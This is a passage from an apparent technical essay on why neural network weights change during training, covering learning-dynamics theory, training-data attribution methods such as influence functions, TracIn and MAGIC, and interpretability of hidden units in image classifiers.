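The table shows results for a small version of Inception, a convolutional network design from Google, trained without data augmentation or weight decay. An accuracy of 9.78 per cent is no better than guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2 per cent of more than a million random labels. Training on random labels took only a little longer than training on true ones. The networks could even fit images made of pure noise.

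Every update in the random-label runs came from the same formula as in normal training and had the same justification, that it reduced the loss. But the labels had nothing to do with whether a picture showed a frog or a truck, so the network could only memorise which label went with which picture. We therefore cannot tell from a drop in the loss whether an update helped the network recognise a kind of object or memorise a single picture.

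Normal training can involve both learning patterns and memorising examples. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the entire training set, and their accuracy on new images declined gradually as the share of random labels rose. The networks were using the remaining pattern and memorising the exceptions with the same weights.

The experiment also showed that a network with millions of weights can store complicated rules, since a network limited to simple ones could not have fitted random labels. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, this undermines the idea that what a network learns applies to new images because the network can in practice represent only simple rules. If training favours simple rules, the preference must come from how the network learns and from the data.

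### When theory does predict the order of learning

For some simplified networks, mathematicians can work out what training will learn first. The easiest case has one input x, one hidden unit and one output, with no ReLU. The input passes through weight a and then weight b, so the output is abx. Let the correct output be sx, where s measures how strongly the input and output go together. With inputs scaled so that x² averages 1, the average squared-error loss, with the customary factor of one half, is

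L = ½(s − ab)²

Gradient descent with learning rate η then makes these changes at each step:

```
change in a = η × b × (s − ab)
change in b = η × a × (s − ab)
```

Each weight's change contains the other weight as a factor. If both start very small, both barely move, even though the error is at its largest. To see how long this lasts, assume that a = b and write u for the product ab. For small steps, u changes at the rate

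du/dt = b × da/dt + a × db/dt = 2ηu(s − u)

where t counts steps. This is the equation for growth towards a limit, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Separating the variables and integrating gives the time at which u reaches half its final value:

t = ln((s − u₀)/u₀) / (2ηs)

where u₀ is the starting value. The time depends mainly on the s in the denominator. With η = 0.01 and u₀ = 0.001, an association of strength 4 is half learned after about 104 steps, while one of strength 1 takes about 345. At step 104, the weaker association has reached less than 1 per cent of its final value.

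*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) proved that a much larger network without ReLU can behave like a collection of these two-weight networks. Each one learns the association between a pattern across the inputs and a pattern across the outputs, and its s is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The larger network learns strong associations first, and its loss falls in stages with flat stretches between them.

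During one of the stages, an engineer could correctly say that training was building up the strongest association the network had not yet learned. This is close to a rationale, but it applies to a pattern spread across all the hidden units and seldom to one weight.

The proof assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, that the starting weights already line up with the associations, and that the learning steps are very small. Saxe and colleagues found that the result was also a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights, and for a network with an S-shaped function in its hidden units. They warned that the match for the S-shaped network probably depended on the task.

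Real convolutional networks depart from these conditions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are highly correlated. Because of ReLU, different images activate different units, so an association can't grow through the same set of weights for every photograph. A network without ReLU computes only a weighted sum of the pixels, which is far too little to sort photographs into 1,000 classes.

Training steps can also be large enough to overshoot a minimum. For a loss of ½hw², where h is the curvature, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which gradient descent on the full training set raised the highest curvature to about 2/η and then held it there. The weights bounced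 back and forth in the directions of highest curvature, while the loss fell over many steps. In such a phase, many individual weight changes mostly undo the previous one.

### The neural tangent kernel

Another theory keeps ReLU but assumes that the weights hardly move. It starts from how much a training step on one image changes the score of another. For a small step,

change in score of x ≈ −η × (output error on x′) × K(x, x′)

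where x′ is the training image. To find K, multiply the rate at which each weight affects the score of x by the rate at which it affects the score of x′, and add up the products over all the weights. K is called the neural tangent kernel, and it acts as a measure of how similar the two images are to the network.

In the small network, K for the left column and the top row is 0.29. With an output error of −0.426 and a learning rate of 1, the formula predicts that training on the left column will raise the score of the top row by 0.123. The actual rise is 0.243. The prediction is too low because filter A gave exactly zero for the top row before the step and a positive number afterwards, so K changed.

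*Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) removed this problem by letting the number of units in each hidden layer go to infinity. With suitable scaling, each weight then moves so little that K stays constant throughout training and determines the whole course of learning. With squared error, the network first fits the label patterns that K makes easiest, and its final predictions have an exact formula. Unlike the linear theory, this one describes networks that can compute complicated functions of the image.

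The drawback of the neural tangent kernel approach is that the hidden layers no longer learn. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the assumptions, which include infinitely wide layers, infinitely small steps and unlimited training time. Under them, each hidden unit's response to a given image stays almost as it was at the random start. Real networks behave differently. In the comparison by Kapoor and colleagues, training raised the agreement between the deeper layers of different networks almost sixfold, under a measure that ignores rotations. This could not have happened if those layers had kept their random features.

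Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a target network with three. When the learning network's output was multiplied by a small number, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the target used, so one could say that training turned a particular unit towards one of the target's features. When the multiplier was large, the loss fell although the weights hardly moved. The improvement came from a great many tiny changes, none of which had an identifiable role of its own.

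### Theories of feature learning

Much recent theory is about the second kind of training, in which the hidden units change. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend the idea of learning in stages to convolutional networks. If two filters have proportional incoming and outgoing weights, their gradients are also proportional, so the weights stay proportional and the two filters act as one. A network that starts with small weights can therefore behave at first as if it had only one filter. The loss levels off when one filter can't reduce it further, then drops when a second begins to act separately.

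In this account, complexity means the number of distinct filters in use, and a weight change during one of the drops can plausibly be explained as helping to add a filter. The results about which networks can act like smaller ones are general, but the detailed analysis of the timing covers only networks with two layers of weights and no ReLU, and it relies partly on heuristic arguments. The flat stretches may disappear if the starting weights are larger.

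*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) shows that in deep ReLU networks, again with small starting weights, the best direction for leaving the starting point has one dominant pattern in the weights of each deep layer. This pattern is stronger than any other by a factor of at least the fourth root of the layer's number, so by at least 2 in the sixteenth layer. The result concerns only the beginning of training.

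The amount of data also affects what a network learns. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) derive the number of training examples per input dimension at which gradient descent on certain networks with two layers of weights begins to find the relevant features. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) compare learning to writing the shortest possible description of the data. A complicated feature lengthens the description of the rule, so it shortens the total only if it helps predict the labels of enough examples. Their theory implies that networks rely on simple shortcuts when data are scarce and switch to more complex features as data increase. Networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark switched features in the predicted order.

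None of this yet amounts to a theory of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) still described feature learning as "poorly understood". Simon and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that the main obstacle is complexity rather than lack of access. But the theory they expect would describe averages over many weights, much as physics describes the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They call a theory that follows the individual weights of a practical network "all but hopeless". If they are right, even a successful theory would not give a reason for most single weight changes.

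### Is the training recipe the explanation?

Perhaps the reason for a single weight change is the wrong thing to ask for. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that we understand a network best through the architecture, loss, learning rule and data that produced it. A program that trains an image classifier can take fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to understand, but the millions of weights it produces are much harder to understand.

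Their argument rests on compression. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. They argue that recognising objects is more like Go, because a network has to store many facts about what things look like, and most of those facts do not follow from a few principles. They cite attempts to shrink ImageNet classifiers, which had trouble getting below about 100,000 weights and still did not produce networks that people could read. A description short enough for people to follow would have to leave out much of what makes the network accurate.

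Lillicrap and Kording concede that the recipe does not explain how a network classifies a picture as a cat. They also concede that the data cannot be communicated simply, because nobody could look through a million labelled photographs and grasp what they imply together. They leave open whether someone will eventually find a readable description of a trained network.

Their view is useful to an engineer who wants to build a better network, because the recipe is the part an engineer can change. Pomerleau, for example, repaired his steering network by changing its training images. The random-label experiment also supports their view. Both runs used the same architecture, loss and learning rule, and the difference in data explains why only one produced a useful classifier.

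An auditor needs to know what a network has learned, as well as how it was trained. Before the van reached the bridge, Pomerleau knew exactly how its network had been built and trained, but he had to examine the trained weights to find out whether the network steered by the road or by the roadside.

The recipe is even less useful to someone deciding whether to believe a particular label. Mutlu's paired networks had the same architecture, loss, learning rule, training images and starting weights, yet they gave different labels to nearly 3 per cent of the digits. An explanation that is the same for both networks cannot account for why one labels a digit as a 4 and the other labels it as a 9. Lillicrap and Kording could reply that the recipe should include the order of the images and the random starting weights. It would then determine the network almost exactly, but the user would still have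 to train the network and test it to find out how it labels that digit.

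## Tracing weight changes back to training images

Training data attribution estimates how much each training image contributed to a single prediction. If a network labels a frog "truck", an engineer can use attribution to look for the images that pushed the network towards that answer.

### Removing an image and retraining

The direct way to find out whether an image mattered is to train the network again without it. For a training image z and a test image x,

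effect of z on x = loss on x after training without z − loss on x after training with z

A positive effect means z helped. In the small network, one step at learning rate 1 on the average gradient of all six lines gives the middle column a probability of 0.600. If we set the left column's gradient to zero in that average and repeat the step from the same starting weights, the probability is 0.577 and the loss is 0.039 higher. The left column therefore helped the network with the middle column.

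Repeating this for every image in ImageNet would take about 1.28 million training runs of roughly 500,000 steps each. The results would also be noisy, because one image among a million has a tiny effect, and the order of the images alone can change some answers, as it did in Mutlu's paired networks. An engineer can measure an image's effect on one particular network by holding the starting weights and the order of the images fixed, or measure its effect on networks trained this way by averaging over many random runs.

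### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that avoids retraining. Suppose that training has found the weights with the lowest possible average loss. Giving one image slightly less weight moves this minimum slightly, and calculus predicts where it goes. The estimated effect of removing z is

effect of z on x ≈ (1/n) × g_x · H⁻¹ g_z

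where n is the number of training images, and g_x and g_z are the gradients of the loss on the two images at the finished weights. H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each entry of the average gradient changes with each weight. Its inverse accounts for the other training images. If they hold the weights firmly in place in some direction, removing z can't move the weights far that way.

For ResNet-50, H would have about 655 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided building it by estimating H⁻¹g_x from a series of products of H with a vector. Each product takes about as long to compute as a gradient.

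"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" tested its influence formula on a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For a digit that the network got wrong, the paper removed each of the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence in turn, and trained the network for another 30,000 steps from the finished weights each time. The estimated and actual changes in the loss on that digit had a correlation of 0.86.

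The estimates were less accurate for larger networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran a similar test on several convolutional networks. For each network they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, then removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time. The table shows how closely the estimated ranking of those images matched the ranking from retraining, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

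| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang's small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from a single test image, so small differences mean little, but the decline from the smallest network to ResNet-50 is clear. Removing weight decay lowered the figure for LeNet on the highest-loss MNIST digit from 0.51 to 0.12, but raised the figure for VGG13 on the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image from 0.63 to 0.73.

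For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. The retraining in this experiment was itself unreliable. When they trained for two more passes without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources. Three of them come from the difference between the formula's assumptions and real training:

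- A network retrained from scratch can settle on quite different weights, whereas the formula describes a small move from the finished ones.
- Programs add a damping term to H so that they can invert it, which holds the weights near their old values.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so retraining also shows the effect of training for longer.

The other two sources are calculation errors, one from treating a curved relationship as linear and one from inverting H only approximately. The first three sources accounted for most of the mismatch in all the experiments.

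Bae and colleagues therefore worked out what influence functions do estimate. It is the effect of adjusting the finished network's weights to raise the loss on z, while penalising any change in its predictions on the training images and any movement away from the old weights. They call the result the proximal Bregman response function. For a ResNet-20 trained on MNIST, the rank correlation of influence estimates was −0.06 with retraining from scratch, 0.09 with retraining from the finished weights, and 0.76 with the proximal Bregman response function. For AlexNet, the corresponding correlations were −0.08, 0.58 and 0.99.

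Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question, and the figures support this conclusion. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what caused a prediction. A small edit to the finished network shows which images it is sensitive to now, but those images may have had a different effect during training. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

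### Adding up gradients during training

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which uses the steps of the training run instead of assuming that training reached a minimum. In its ideal form, each step uses one image, and an image's score is the total amount by which the steps that used it lowered the loss on x. The scores of all the training images add up to the total fall in the loss on x, so TracIn divides this fall among the images, as Lan and colleagues divided a fall in loss among the weights.

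With batches there is no obvious way to divide the actual fall, so TracIn uses the fall that the gradients predict:

score of z for x = sum over steps that used z of (η/b) × g_z · g_x

Here η is the learning rate, b is the batch size, and both gradients use the weights at that step. The product g_z · g_x multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. It is positive when a step that lowers the loss on z would also lower the loss on x. Pruthi and colleagues call images with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

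In the example of the step on the left column, the learning rate is 1 and the batch contains one image. The middle column also has the label 1 and produces the same activations one position further right, so its gradient is identical to the left column's. The score is therefore 0.234, the same fall in loss that the gradient predicted for the left column.

| Test image | Label | TracIn score of the left column | Actual fall in loss |
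|---|---|---|---|
| Middle column | 1 | 0.234 | 0.203 |
| Right column | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top row | 0 | −0.056 | −0.117 |

These scores follow the usual convention that ReLU has a slope of 0 when its input is exactly zero. With a slope of 1, the middle column's gradient would gain nonzero entries for the right-hand weights of filter B, but the score would stay at 0.234 because the left column's gradient is zero for those weights. The top row's score would change from −0.056 to −0.103, much closer to the actual change, because filter A gives exactly zero for that row before the step.

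For the earlier step on all six lines, TracIn divides 0.234 by the batch size of six and gives 0.039, the same as the measured effect of removing the left column. Over several steps, the two values no longer match. Suppose the network trains on the left column and then on the top row. Leaving out the first step now raises the final loss on the middle column by 0.175, but the TracIn score is still 0.234. Without the first step, the second starts from different weights and changes them differently, which TracIn does not account for.

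Computing TracIn exactly would also require the weights from every step, so Pruthi and colleagues instead save a few checkpoints (copies of the weights) during training, compute η × g_z · g_x at each one and add up the results. They tested this on a ResNet-56 after changing the labels of 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images to a plausible wrong class. A mislabelled image tends to score highly for its influence on itself, since few other images help the network fit its label. When they ranked the training images by this score, the top fifth contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and another rival method.

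The test shows that TracIn can find bad labels, but it used only the last layer's weights, so it provides little evidence about changes in the hidden layers. Pruthi and colleagues also argue that removing an image is sometimes the wrong way to measure its influence. If the training set contains two copies of a photograph that together had a large effect, removing just one may change nothing, whereas TracIn gives credit to both.

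### Learning from thousands of retrained networks

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, accepted the cost of retraining and tried to get more from each run. They trained 300,000 small ResNets, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For every test image, they then fitted a formula that predicts a network's output from the list of images in its half:

predicted margin = θ₀ + sum of θ_i over the training images i in the subset

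The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The fitted number θ_i is the attribution for training image i, and a penalty on large values keeps most attributions at or near zero. For new random halves of the training set, predicted and actual outputs had a correlation above 0.99. The success of such a simple sum is surprising, given how much the weights interact during training.

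Because the formula predicts how removing training images affects a network's output, Ilyas and colleagues could search for the smallest set whose removal would change an answer. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or 0.4 per cent of the total, made networks misclassify the image. Changing the labels of 35 chosen training images had the same effect. The attributions also revealed test images that had near-duplicates in the training set.

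Each network took 17 seconds to train, so a machine with eight graphics processors could produce all 300,000 in about a week. Training that many networks with the ResNet-50 recipe would be impractical. The formula describes the average behavior of many networks trained from different random starts, so any one network may behave differently on a particular image.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, looked for a cheaper substitute. Like the neural tangent kernel, TRAK treats the network's output as if it depended on the weights in a straight line. Attribution then becomes a problem in logistic regression, for which statisticians have a standard formula. For a two-class network it is roughly

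score of z for x ≈ φ(x) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p)

φ is the gradient of the network's output, which TRAK shortens by multiplying it by a random matrix. Φ is a table with one such gradient for each training image, and p is the probability that the network gives to z's correct label. The inverse does the same job as H⁻¹ in an influence function, but the table is small enough to invert. TRAK averages the scores from a handful of networks. On CIFAR-10 it could match datamodels at between a hundredth and a thousandth of the cost, and it predicted outputs much better than TracIn or influence functions did.

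Park and colleagues also defined the test that most later work uses, the linear datamodeling score. A researcher retrains the network on many random subsets of the training data and, for each test image, adds up the attributions of the training images in each subset. The score is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained networks' outputs, averaged over the test images. Using subsets avoids the weak signal from removing one image at a time.

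### Replaying the training run

Random starting weights limit all such predictions, because two runs on identical data can give different answers, and no attribution method can predict that difference from the data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore fixes the starting weights and the order of the images, so that the network depends only on the data. It then computes exactly how fast the loss on x changes with the weight given to each training image.

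The difference from TracIn is easiest to see for plain gradient descent. For an image used at step t of a run that ends with the weights at T, the two methods compute

```
TracIn:   (η/b) × g_x(t) · g_z(t)
MAGIC:    (η/b) × g_x(T) · (I − ηH(T−1)) … (I − ηH(t+1)) g_z(t)
```

H(s) is the Hessian for the batch at step s, and I is the identity matrix. Each bracket accounts for how one later step responds to the change that z made, which TracIn left out in the two-step example. MAGIC avoids building these matrices by starting from the gradient of the loss on x at the final weights and working back through the recorded run one step at a time, much as backpropagation works back through the layers.

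This requires the weights from every step, in reverse order. Storing them all for ResNet-50 would take tens of terabytes. *GUILD* (2026) describes an algorithm called REPLAY, which stores only a few checkpoints and reruns the same updates to recreate the weights in between. The number of stored checkpoints grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. When they removed a random 1 per cent of the training images and retrained, MAGIC's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses, which the earlier methods did not. Its accuracy declined as they removed more of the data, because the derivative is exact only for very small changes. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), Chen, Golubovic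 and colleagues repeated the test with ten random seeds and 500 test images, and found correlations of 0.91 after removing 1 per cent of the training images and 0.78 after removing 5 per cent.

The total computing time depends on how many predictions need an explanation. Each test image requires its own replay, which takes three to five times as long as training the network. For the ResNet-9, this is about 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, so covering all 10,000 test images would take more than 100 days. Chen and colleagues tried to use fewer replays by running each on a mixture of test images and then estimating the individual results. With 100 replays for 500 test images, their best method reached a correlation of 0.45, half the correlation from 500 separate replays.

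MAGIC also works only if the result changes smoothly with small changes in the data, which is not true of many standard training procedures. Engineers can often find a variant that meets this condition, or treat the weights after a few hundred steps as the starting point. In the second case, MAGIC cannot attribute anything to the images used in those early steps. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proves an error bound for a different way of predicting the effect of deletions, but also assumes that training is stable.

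Approximate versions of the backward calculation are less reliable. Deng, Hu and colleagues found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) that existing ones assumed plain gradient descent even for networks trained with AdamW. On a convolutional network trained on MNIST at a learning rate of 0.0001, correcting this raised the correlation between the method's predictions and the results of retraining from 0.12 to 0.51. The corrected method reached 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but 0.09 at 0.001. Errors also accumulated over the training steps after an image was used, so the method ranked images used early in training least accurately.

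Length may be a problem for exact replay too. The ResNet-9 run in the original MAGIC test had only 600 steps, compared with roughly 500,000 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) replayed a run of 30,518 steps for a language model learning arithmetic. The gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with each step backwards, or by a factor of more than 10⁵² over the whole run. Ordinary 32-bit numbers only go up to about 10³⁸, and 44.7 per cent of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size gave finite scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

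Engineers can currently accurately identify which training images caused a few predictions of a small image classifier. For a full ImageNet training run, they can use either rough estimates or an exact method that nobody in these studies tested on a run that long.

### What a list of images explains

A list of influential images is most useful for finding problems in the training data. A person can check the labels of the images at the top of a TracIn ranking and correct any mistakes. In Pruthi and colleagues' test, this improved accuracy more than corrections based on the rival methods. Near-duplicates of test images are also easy to recognise.

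Planted data can be harder to spot. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) uses CIFAR-10 images with a planted trigger that makes a network choose the wrong class, such as deer for a cat. Anyone who sees several of these images together may notice the trigger. Koh and Liang, however, changed training images in ways people could not see. They retrained the top layer of an Inception network to tell dogs from fish, and altering one of its 1,800 training images reversed the answer for 335 of 591 test images. An attribution method could identify the altered image, but a person looking at it would find nothing wrong.

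Even an accurate list of influential training images does not identify which property of the images the network used. When Koh and Liang looked up the training images that had most helped the same network recognise a clownfish, some were of dogs. The influence scores showed that these images helped but not why. In Pomerleau's training drive, the grass and the road appeared together throughout. A perfect attribution method would have returned frames showing both, so he still would not have known which one the network used to steer.

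The same limit applies to the small network. About 39 per cent of the left column's score of 0.234 comes from strengthening filter A, another 39 per cent from weakening filter B, and the rest from the output weights. The score is the same whether the network got better at detecting edges or stopped subtracting for brightness.

Koh and Liang also studied which properties of a training example z matter, by calculating how the loss on a test input x would change if z were slightly different. They used this method on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing most of the children from the training data so that three of the remaining four were readmitted. The model then made many mistakes on children. Influence scores identified those four patients, and the second calculation identified the variable that recorded whether a patient was a child. This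 worked because each of the model's 127 inputs had a name. The inputs to an image classifier are pixels, so someone must still decide whether the important ones show an ear, a shadow or the grass behind the animal.

*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), a study of a vision transformer that recognises individual animals, therefore combines two methods. It finds the training images that contributed most to a concept, then makes heatmaps of the important pixels in those images to look for the visual cues involved.

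The lists may also hold for only one network. Lee and colleagues ranked the same blocks of training text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the rankings were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.01 and 0.09. Broad categories of text did keep their importance across runs. If convolutional networks behave the same way, the claim that a particular photograph caused an error could be true of one network and false of another trained on the same images. Attributing the error to a kind of photograph might be correct for both networks and is closer to a rationale, but someone has to work out what the photographs have in common.

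## What hidden units detect and whether people can read them

Researchers can look for the property a network used by finding out what its hidden units respond to, rather than working back from training photographs. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, think it reasonable to expect that single units might represent something meaningful. If a unit deep in ResNet-50 turned out to detect wheels, its 4,608 weights would have a shared purpose, and there would be a reason for a training step that made it respond more strongly to wheels.

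### Images that activate a unit

The simplest way to find out what a hidden unit detects is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most strongly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the modern use of such pictures to Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who in 2014 found that the early layers of a network like AlexNet responded to edges and the deeper layers to increasingly complex patterns.

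Top images have the same weakness as Pomerleau's training drive. If they all show dogs on grass, the unit may be responding to the dogs or to the grass. Top images are also a small and extreme sample. Someone who sees only nine of ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs learns little about the thousands that activate the unit moderately, and those activations also pass to the next layer.

Feature visualisation gets round the first problem by making an image instead of finding one. A program starts from random noise and carries backpropagation one stage further than training does, past the first layer's weights to the pixels. It then changes each pixel in the direction that raises the unit's activation a:

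new pixel = old pixel + step size × ∂a/∂(pixel)

In this method, called gradient ascent, the program changes the image while the weights stay fixed. After several hundred steps, the image contains patterns that strongly activate the unit. The program added all of these patterns to increase the activation, so none are there merely because they tend to appear next to dogs.

In the network with ten weights, gradient ascent can produce different pictures for the same filter, depending on the starting image. Filter A responds where a bright pixel lies to the left of a dark one. If the left column starts at a brightness of 0.5 and the other columns are dark, gradient ascent brightens the left column to the maximum of 1, and the filter's average activation reaches 0.5. If the left and middle columns both start at 0.5, gradient ascent brightens the middle column and leaves the left one unchanged,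 and the average again reaches 0.5, the highest value possible. Neither picture is more correct, and a person has to notice that both contain a bright-to-dark edge.

Many different images can strongly activate a unit in a deep network. Adjusting an image only to maximise a unit's activation usually produces a fine, static-like pattern that resembles nothing recognisable, so researchers add restrictions. For example, they shift and rotate the image slightly at every step so that only robust patterns survive. The resulting picture depends partly on these restrictions and may show only one of the things that activate the unit. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) pointed out that existing techniques assumed each unit detected one type of feature. An output unit for grocery stores, however, must respond to both shelves of vegetables and shopfronts. The paper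 therefore sorted the photographs that most activated a unit into groups and made a separate visualisation from each group.

### Matching units to labelled objects

Both methods end with a person looking at pictures and naming what they have in common. David Bau and colleagues replaced the person with a score in a method called Network Dissection, which they introduced in 2017. They assembled more than 60,000 images in which people had marked the regions showing about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, the program enlarges the feature map to the size of the image and keeps only the places where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5 per cent. It then compares these places with each concept's marked regions over the whole collection:

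overlap = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in either region

Suppose a unit's strongest activations cover 1,000 pixels, dogs' heads cover 3,000, and the two share 400. Their overlap is the 400 shared pixels divided by the 3,600 pixels that either covers, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best overlap exceeded 0.04, so this one would count as a dog-head detector even though 600 of its 1,000 pixels lie outside any dog's head.

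When they mixed the units of an AlexNet layer with a random rotation, far fewer concepts matched a unit, although the rotated layer held the same information. Kapoor and colleagues similarly found that rotation worsened the match between two networks. Single units therefore match human concepts more often than arbitrary combinations of units do. The score only covers concepts on the list, though. A unit that detects something nobody thought to label gets a low score, as does one that detects two labelled things equally.

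### What happens when a unit is removed

A unit may respond to dogs without affecting how the network classifies dogs. To test whether it matters, researchers set its activation to zero and see which answers change. The small network's answers change like this:

| Line in the image | Both units | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left column | 0.574 | 0.450 | 0.622 |
| Middle column | 0.574 | 0.450 | 0.622 |
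| Right column | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Top row | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| Middle row | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| Bottom row | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With both units, the network's output is on the correct side of 0.5 for four lines. Removing either unit leaves two, so A and B are equally important by overall accuracy. The separate rows show that without A the network can no longer recognise vertical lines, and without B it can no longer reject horizontal ones.

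Ari Morcos and colleagues used overall accuracy in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). As DeepMind (2018), where they worked, explained, deleting an important unit should damage classification badly and deleting an unimportant one should hardly matter. They also measured how strongly each unit favoured one class:

selectivity = (average for its favourite class − average for the others) ÷ (sum of the two)

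A unit whose activation averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much damage deleting it did. "Cat units" mattered no more than units with no obvious preference. Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on partly random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done, and found that the more a network had to memorise, the fewer deletions it could withstand.

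In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020), Bau and colleagues reached a different view by examining one class at a time. They used a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. They removed the units that mattered most for telling ski resorts from other places, a test on which guessing scores 50 per cent.

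| Units in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty of this layer's 512 units made almost all of its contribution to recognising ski resorts, yet removing them barely changed overall accuracy, which is what Morcos and colleagues had measured. Units that were among the four most important for many classes tended to match a labelled concept more closely. The studies differ on interpretability partly because they define it differently. A unit that detects snow has a clear meaning and may help to identify several classes, but its selectivity is low because it favours none of them.

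*What One Neuron Knows*, a newsletter summary of the 2020 work, also describes an attack. Bau and colleagues changed an image imperceptibly, which altered the responses of a few key units and made the network misclassify the image in predictable ways. The attack is useful evidence because a particular error can be predicted from what the units do. Removing a unit is less conclusive on its own, because it may change nothing if another unit does the same job.

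### Reading an algorithm from the weights

Removing a unit shows that it matters but not how it works. To learn how it works, a researcher has to explain its weights. The best-known success is in InceptionV1, the 2014 version of Google's Inception design. Each of the network's main blocks runs filters of several sizes in parallel branches and stacks their feature maps. Researchers label the blocks 3a, 3b, 4a and so on, from early to late.

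In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that a network consists of features joined by weights into circuits, and that people can understand both. One of their main examples was a family of units in layer 3b that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds to curves at a different angle, and together they cover all orientations.

Most of the filters that build these units are 5×5. Each weight determines how much the curve detector's activation changes when an earlier unit responds at that position in the grid. Olah and colleagues found that the large positive weights from a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer lay along an arc with the same shape as the curve the later unit detects. At each point on the arc, a short piece of curve running in the right direction raises the activation. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative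 weights there, so a curve bending the wrong way lowers it. Across the family of curve detectors, the pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the curve each one detects.

This reading explains the deeper layer's weights in terms of earlier units whose meaning is already known, a step Pomerleau never had to take with ALVINN. It simplifies the network slightly, because Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights of the 5×5 filters by those of the 1×1 filters before them, ignoring the ReLU in between.

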